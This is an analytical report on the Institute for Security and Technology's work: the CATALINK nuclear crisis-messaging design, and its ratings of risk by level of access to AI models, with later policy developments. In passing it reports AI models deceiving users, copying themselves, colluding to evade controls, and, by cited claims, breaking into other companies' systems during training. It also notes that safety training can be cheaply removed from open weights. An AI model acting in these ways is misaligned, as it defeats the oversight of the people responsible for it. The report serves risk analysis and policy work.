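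The prospects for treaties have since worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work with three major nuclear powers. But it suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons might be easier to reach than agreements on either subject alone. Kimball opposes settling for less than binding rules, because a new government can reverse a national policy.

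### CATALINK and the failure it addresses

CATALINK, the Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) main proposal for better communication, would let the leaders of nuclear-armed states exchange short text messages when other links have failed. Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, proposed the idea at a Stanford workshop in January 2019. IST, then called Technology for Global Security, developed it with the Nautilus Institute and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security at a second workshop that October. The three organisations published the design in the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020).

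They worried that an attacker would probably hit communications early in a war, which might leave leaders who wanted to stop it with no way to tell each other. They quoted Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, who pointed out in 1987 that the Washington–Moscow hotline could work during a nuclear war only if both sides spared each other's capitals.

The other gap is that each existing hotline connects only two parties, and some pairs of countries have no hotline. Reiner said in 2022 that NATO, Russia and France, for example, had no way to talk at the same time. A crisis over Ukraine could involve four or five nuclear powers, whose leaders would have to pass messages along separate lines while the situation changed.

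### How a message would travel

The system has three parts. The Puck is a small, very simple computer for writing and reading messages. The Broker connects it to whatever networks are available and picks a route. The ROCCS (Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communications System) is a permanent network of relays for use when the other networks fail. It would be a mesh, in which each relay can pass messages to several others, so messages can still get through if there is a gap in the network.

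A message would take these steps:

1. Long before any crisis, representatives of the two countries meet in person and exchange secret keys. Without this they cannot communicate at all.
2. In a crisis, an authorised user starts the Puck and proves their identity, perhaps with a password and a physical security key.
3. The user types a short text, and the Puck encrypts it with a key that only the sender and recipient hold.
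4. The Broker sends it by satellite, fibre-optic cable, radio or the ROCCS.
5. The recipient's Puck decrypts the text, and only then returns a receipt.

The encryption method also shows whether anyone has altered a message in transit. Because both sides received their keys in person, a forger without a key could not produce a valid message. This is an advantage over phone calls now that AI can imitate voices. An enemy without a key might still force an operator to write a false message, so the designers suggested secret distress codes.

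CATALINK's designers estimated that one message would take about ten minutes, including a first translation, if someone was ready at the other end. A question and an answer could therefore take 20 minutes, while Reiner spoke of a president having four minutes. Messages that both sides had agreed and translated in advance would be faster, but CATALINK looks better suited to the hours before a launch, or to stopping a war that has begun, than to checking an alarm when missiles appear to be in the air.

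The relays are the hardest part to build. The designers preferred to put many of them on ships, which would face fewer regulators than aircraft and be harder to destroy than ground stations. They wanted the network to run all the time, because emergency equipment that nobody uses tends to fail, and because constant encrypted traffic would hide when leaders were talking. They cited mesh networks that worked in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina and in New York after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Both networks covered part of a city, which is much easier than crossing an ocean during a nuclear war.

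### Why the design is simple and open

Reiner often repeats Grosse's principle that complexity is the enemy of security. An ordinary phone contains millions of lines of code from many suppliers, and nobody can check all of it. A device that only sends text needs far less code, so engineers from every country could read the whole program.

Open source serves the same purpose between rivals. Anyone can inspect the code for hidden access, and the designers chose an open processor architecture so that countries could examine the chip design too. Minnich (2020) described the aim in the title *Hardware That Is Less Untrusted*. Each sender would also choose the cipher, so no country would have to rely on an American standard.

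Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The 2020 design used seL4, an operating-system core that already had such a proof. That proof does not cover the rest of the Puck, and in 2022 Reiner said the Puck and Broker code still had to be verified. A proof also cannot show that the specification was right or that a factory made the chip as designed.

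### Comparison with existing hotlines

The biggest advantage of existing hotlines is that they are already in place. Reiner called the American–Russian link very reliable, and there are also channels between defence officials. IST would keep all of these and add CATALINK.

CATALINK would add the ability to message several leaders at once, routes that might survive an attack, and equipment that each country builds for itself. A leader could still write to only one counterpart, and others on the network could not read the message. CATALINK would also replace some use of WhatsApp, which is convenient but poorly suited to a nuclear crisis. Reiner said that diplomats commonly rely on the app.

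### Progress by late 2026

CATALINK remains a design with some prototype code. IST's *The CATALINK Brief* (May 2026) cites code on GitHub but no working network, and describes interest from nuclear-armed states as still to come. Switzerland and Germany fund the project and support it diplomatically, but neither has nuclear weapons. IST and the European Leadership Network have described CATALINK as past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear powers to evaluate. That is a fair description of the design, but the system is not finished.

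Money is part of the reason. Under the 2020 plan, a first Puck would cost $10–12 million and the network roughly $18–22 million over two years. Either sum is many times what IST spent on its entire nuclear programme in 2021. Reiner has said that the obstacle is more political than technical, and that officials are understandably incredulous when a Californian nonprofit offers their president a device for nuclear crises. He acknowledged that the relay network is also a serious technical problem.

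IST has recently put much of its effort into persuasion. In December 2025 it released a short film about the system, narrated by Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO. On 18 February 2026 it held a workshop in Geneva, which it described in *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026). Participants played out a crisis among four fictional nuclear powers after damage to undersea cables cut internet and military links. As more systems failed, they could no longer tell deliberate deception from technical faults. They tried to communicate through social media and public speeches, which caused new doubts about who was telling the truth. The exercise supports the case for a trusted channel, but the participants do not seem to have tested whether CATALINK would provide one.

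### Whether leaders would answer and trust the equipment

A hotline is useless if nobody responds. Reiner said in 2022 that China "won't pick up the phone". David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told the Geneva workshop that even the most resilient military link will fail if one side hesitates to reply. The 2020 designers proposed daily test signals, regular rehearsals, agreed response times and an aide who would keep the Puck near the leader, as an aide does with the American nuclear codes. IST says the system would be useful even if only some nuclear powers joined.

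These measures would help when an official is unprepared or lacks permission to reply, but not when a government stays silent on purpose, perhaps to keep an opponent guessing or to avoid looking weak. Text has a small advantage here, since a leader can read a message without answering it immediately. But a country that refuses calls today might also refuse to exchange keys, and then no message could reach it.

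IST has a better answer to distrust of a rival's equipment. When Docker asked about tampering, Reiner said each country would choose its own hardware. IST's *About CATALINK* explains that governments would build their own devices from parts they trust, and that IST would invite outside teams to try to break in before anyone used the system. Countries without suitable factories might need a neutral manufacturer, and the 2020 designers wanted that manufacturer to be open to inspection. A badly built Puck in one capital could still expose messages that other governments sent there.

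IST accepts that countries would have to own and maintain the ROCCS together. Encryption would stop a rival from reading messages that passed through its relays, but not from switching the relays off. The network would need enough independent routes to keep working if that happened. The countries would also have to agree on who repairs and updates it, at a time when they cannot agree on a successor to New START.

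## How access to AI models affects their risk

A company that publishes an AI model gives up most of its control over who uses it and for what, whereas a government can decide which software enters its nuclear command posts. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, the first of IST's two reports on this subject, Brammer (2023) examined how a foundation model's risks change as outsiders get more access to it.

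Brammer considers "open" and "closed" too crude, because a developer can release any combination of a model's parts, which include the code that sets its structure, the weights, the training data, and the code for training and running it. Companies also use "open source" loosely. Meta called Llama 2 open source, although its licence charged the very largest companies and barred people from using it to train other models.

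### Seven levels of access

Brammer replaces the two labels with a gradient of seven levels, based partly on earlier work by the AI researcher Irene Solaiman. Two of the levels involve an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing directly | Everything |
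| 1. Paper publication | Read how the model works and perhaps try to copy it | Nothing in the paper, though the model stays private |
| 2. Query API | Send inputs and receive outputs | Any user's access |
| 3. Modular API | Also study some components or training details, without altering the model | Any user's access |
| 4. Gated download | Register or apply, then download, run and alter a copy | Permission to download, but not existing copies |
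| 5. Non-gated download | Download some components without registering or accepting terms | Only the parts it has not released |
| 6. Fully open | Download every component | Nothing |

These levels have no connection with RAND's five levels of security for weights.

Limits on who can get a model may not work for long. In February 2023, Meta began approving researchers one by one for access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights online.

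### Six risks, upstream and downstream

Brammer calls a risk upstream if it comes from the model or its developer's choices, and downstream if it comes from what users do. The distinction helps to show whose behaviour a safeguard has to change. The report covers six risks:

- Race to the bottom (upstream): developers cut corners on safety to release models sooner than their competitors.
- Malicious use (downstream): people use AI for fraud, disinformation, repression, attacks on infrastructure or conflict between states.
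- Capability overhang (upstream): a model turns out to have abilities that its developer did not foresee.
- Compliance failure (both): developers or users ignore the laws, licence terms or technical limits meant to control a model.
- Taking the human out of the loop (both): a model acts on its own decisions without human checks, deceives its users or copies itself. Brammer notes that this was also the central worry in IST's 2023 study of nuclear command.
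- Reinforcing bias (upstream): flawed design or skewed training data entrenches prejudice and economic inequality.

### The ratings

Brammer rates each risk at each level as low (L), low-medium (LM), medium (M), medium-high (MH) or high (H).

| Risk | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | L | M | L | M | MH | H | H |
| Malicious use | L | L | LM | M | MH | MH | H |
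| Capability overhang | L | LM | L | L | MH | MH | H |
| Compliance failure | L | L | L | L | M | MH | H |
| Human out of the loop | L | L | L | L | M | MH | H |
| Reinforcing bias | MH | L | H | MH | M | M | M |

The text rates compliance failure at Level 5 as medium in one place and medium-high later. The table uses medium-high because Brammer gives a specific reason for that rating.

The risks of malicious use, capability overhang, compliance failure and loss of human control generally rise with access. Overhang risk dips at the API levels because the developer can monitor what users discover and cut them off. The compliance ratings have some outside support. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

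The race to the bottom gets its highest rating only under the assumption that one winner takes most of the market. Once anyone can download a strong model, every competitor has to beat it, and some may skip safety work to do so. That pressure would probably be weaker if many suppliers could prosper.

Bias follows a different pattern, peaking at query access, where millions of people may receive a model's answers without being able to see how it produced them. Downloadable models have fewer users and get more scrutiny, but a developer that corrects a bias cannot make people replace their old copies.

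The biggest change comes between Levels 3 and 4, when copies leave the developer's servers. Five of the six ratings rise at that point, and overhang jumps from low to medium-high. The old distinction between open and closed may therefore have been better than Brammer suggests, if "open" means that outsiders hold a copy. Level 1 also fits awkwardly into the sequence, because a company can publish a paper about a model and sell API access to it as well. The model's bias rating could then be either low or high.

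### How much evidence is behind the ratings

The ratings came from six months of working-group meetings, interviews and a survey, and many rest on expert judgement. Brammer writes that no known study had found a case of AI taking the human out of the loop, so the seven ratings for that risk are the group's best estimate. For capability overhang, she relied on limited research and the group's consensus.

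Brammer also treated unknowns as increasing risk. This caution is reasonable, but it means a high rating may reflect ignorance as well as evidence of danger. She does not say how many survey responses she received or how far the experts disagreed. They may have disagreed a good deal, since the contributors included Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, and David Evan Harris, who called unsecured AI "an enormous risk", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

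### Weights without training data

Brammer lists Mistral 7B, a 2023 model from the French company Mistral, as fully open (Level 6). Anyone could download its weights, but Mistral did not publish the training data. Brammer defines a Level 6 model as one with every component available, so Mistral 7B belongs at Level 5. Moving it there lowers its ratings for malicious use, capability overhang, compliance failure and loss of human control from high to medium-high. Its ratings for bias and the race to the bottom stay the same.

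Many newer models raise the same problem. The European Open Source AI Index describes DeepSeek's models as "at best" open weights, because the company has kept its training data private.

Withholding a model's training data seems unlikely to reduce misuse, because someone who wants to remove its safeguards needs the weights, not the data. Brammer's main evidence for the high misuse rating at Level 6 is an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. But Llama 2 came with licence terms, so it probably belongs at Level 4. The experiment therefore supports a high rating wherever outsiders hold the weights. Publishing the data too would mainly help people who want to audit or rebuild a model.

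The definitions cause some of this trouble. Brammer lists weights among the parts a developer might withhold from a "downloadable" model, but without the weights, nobody could use the model until they had trained it. A separate level for models with published weights would have been clearer.

### Marginal risk and other gaps

Brammer rated risks but only described benefits, so her ratings cannot show whether openness does more harm than good.

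They also do not measure marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do. Suppose a company publishes a model that writes convincing scam emails. If criminals can already download several models that do this equally well, the release adds little risk. It would add much more if the model could also find software flaws that no other available tool can find, but its misuse rating would be the same.

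Brammer applies a similar idea to technical papers. She writes that a paper's danger depends partly on whether readers could have learned the same things elsewhere, and that the people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the findings but not to discover them on their own. She does not apply this reasoning to downloadable models.

The ratings also don't account for capability, so a weak model and a very powerful one get the same rating if their developers release them in the same way. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a difference that large probably matters.

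Cost and ease of use also affect who can benefit or do harm. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Release* (2025) that running Llama 3.1 405B locally required at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000, even at reduced precision. The download was free, but many researchers could not afford to run the model. A closed chatbot with a simple interface may be more useful than a downloadable model to a criminal with few technical skills, so Brammer's low-medium misuse rating for query access may be too low for crude, large-scale misuse.

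### The case for open models

Supporters argue that openness can make AI safer. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report on a meeting of more than 45 experts and the six weeks of work that preceded it. They argue that published weights let independent researchers examine a model's inner workings, test it in languages and cultures its developer may neglect, and build shared safety tools. Some standard measurements require the probabilities behind each answer, which developers do not provide through ordinary APIs. People who run their own copy also know that a supplier will not change it without warning.

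François and colleagues also draw on the history of cybersecurity. The US government's cybersecurity agency has written that security specialists generally think publishing their tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a defender can patch a software flaw, whereas Brammer notes that many kinds of AI misuse, such as disinformation, are harder and more expensive to defend against.

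Open models also offer independence. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, one advantage of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is that no government order can turn it off. Government control over access became a more practical concern in July 2026, when CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest closed models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases.

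Brammer accepts that openness has often increased scrutiny and competition, but she argues that developers can provide many of the same benefits through gating, limits on use and structured access (widening access in stages). She adds that the benefits of openness take time and work by many people, while one person with a downloaded model can do harm.

This is a good answer for safety research, because a company can give auditors deep access without publishing the weights. It is a weaker answer for a hospital that must keep patient data on its own computers, or a country that does not want to depend on a foreign supplier. Gating also does little to reduce misuse by Brammer's own ratings, which are medium-high with or without it. Access through the developer's servers gives more control, but the developer, or its government, decides who can use the model.

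### Measures against malicious use

IST's second report, *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024), concentrates on one of the six risks, malicious use. It divides a model's life into seven stages and proposes measures to reduce that risk at each. Measures taken at an early stage can reduce harm that would occur later. For example, a developer can test a model before release for ways criminals could use it to commit fraud.

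The last column below is partly an inference from Kangeter's discussion of openness.

| Stage | Examples of measures | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preprocessing | Disclose sources; remove suspicious data | Still useful |
| Model architecture | Share secure methods; protect models from theft | Theft protection no longer matters |
| Training and evaluation | Audit security; simulate attacks; pay people to find flaws | Useful, but users can undo safety training |
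| Deployment | Watch for misuse in real time | Works only on servers the developer controls |
| Application | Require human oversight; restrict what apps may do | Hard to enforce |
| User interaction | Prosecute offenders under existing law | Works if police can find them |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Offer protected ways to report misuse; keep watching the model | Reporting works, but direct monitoring mostly does not |

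For open models, Kangeter recommends concentrating on the early stages, because developers lose most of their control later. That makes sense, but the Llama 2 experiment shows how cheaply someone can remove one early safeguard. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data would probably be harder to reverse. But Kangeter's data measures deal mainly with privacy, unethical sources and tampering, and he does not estimate how much any of the measures would reduce misuse.

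His examples also suggest that open and closed models are hard to compare. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models to produce social media comments and fake accounts, though they struggled to attract real engagement. OpenAI could investigate because the models ran on its servers. Nobody can monitor downloaded copies in the same way, so the known cases probably understate the misuse of open models.

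### IST's advice to NIST

In March 2025 IST commented on draft guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Steven Kelly, then IST's chief trust officer, signed the letter, which appears in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It recommended that NIST:

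- adopt Kangeter's seven stages, because NIST's broader ones overlapped and made it harder to match each measure to a stage;
- recognise that AI agents blur legal responsibility, since their later actions may have little connection with what the person who deployed them intended;
- treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, which might exceed its authorised task or work with other agents to avoid controls;
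- add a "Practice 6.6", under which developers would record the misuse they caught, the misuse they first missed and the reasons safeguards failed, then improve their methods and share the lessons.

The warning about insider threats now looks well judged. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), on White House AI policy, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training.

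These incidents are also evidence against some of the 2023 ratings. Brammer rated the risk of losing human control as low whenever a model stayed on its developer's servers, because she expected a responsible developer to maintain safeguards. Agents are now so capable that a low rating for closed models is no longer credible.

### The ratings in 2026

Open-weight models have come closer to the best closed ones, at least in cybersecurity. According to ThreatCluster's *Open-Weight AI Models Narrow Cybersecurity Capability Gap*, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. But The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest gains the institute had measured, and that it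 was unclear whether open models would match them.

The gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the marginal risk of publishing a model. Publishing one no better than those already available for download gives attackers little that is new. If a company published the strongest closed model, attackers might gain new abilities several months early. Keeping that model closed gives defenders more time to repair their systems, though perhaps not very much.

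Brammer was right that it would be hard to control foreign models with national rules. Her example was Falcon 40B, from the United Arab Emirates, but the main concern in Washington is now China. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face built from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right points, because developers lose control of their models once they publish the weights. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by October 2026 the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models.

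American policy has become friendlier to domestic open models. The government's July 2025 AI plan said they had "geostrategic value", as Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter in August 2026 arguing that US leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem. The same month, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the government's voluntary testing scheme would leave out open models. Xinhua adds that the scheme covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and that open models might face review later if their abilities jump.

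This is nearly the reverse of Brammer's ratings, which put most risks highest for fully open models. The government's argument is reasonable, because the most capable models are closed and capability matters at least as much as access. But if a test finds a serious problem, a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall published weights. A review after publication could therefore come too late, which makes testing before release especially valuable for a powerful open model.

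IST's work reached the officials considering these questions. A footnote in comments from a software industry association, SIIA (2024), shows that the US telecommunications agency NTIA cited Brammer when it asked for public views on open weights. That citation is weak evidence of influence on policy. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* describes NTIA's later report as far more positive about open models than President Biden's earlier executive order.

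### What Reiner has said

Reiner has said little publicly about open models. Both IST reports include thanks to him for guidance and strategy. When IST released Brammer's report, he called it the beginning of a larger effort to find technical and policy solutions (Institute for Security and Technology, *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks*, 2023).

Two months later, he was more specific in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST’s AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024), saying that too much of the discussion about open-source AI was "ill-defined and lacks nuance", and that people generally knew the benefits of openness while the risks remained vague. He is right about the definitions, as the Mistral case shows, but the benefits are less well established than he suggested. Özcan and colleagues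 found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and had to infer those effects from research on open science and open-source software.

Reiner doesn't say in either statement which models companies should publish or whether governments should restrict them. He also didn't call for limits on open weights in his 2025 remark about DeepSeek. Readers can reasonably infer that he wants more precise risk assessments before models are released, but not that he opposes open models or agrees with every rating in Brammer's report.
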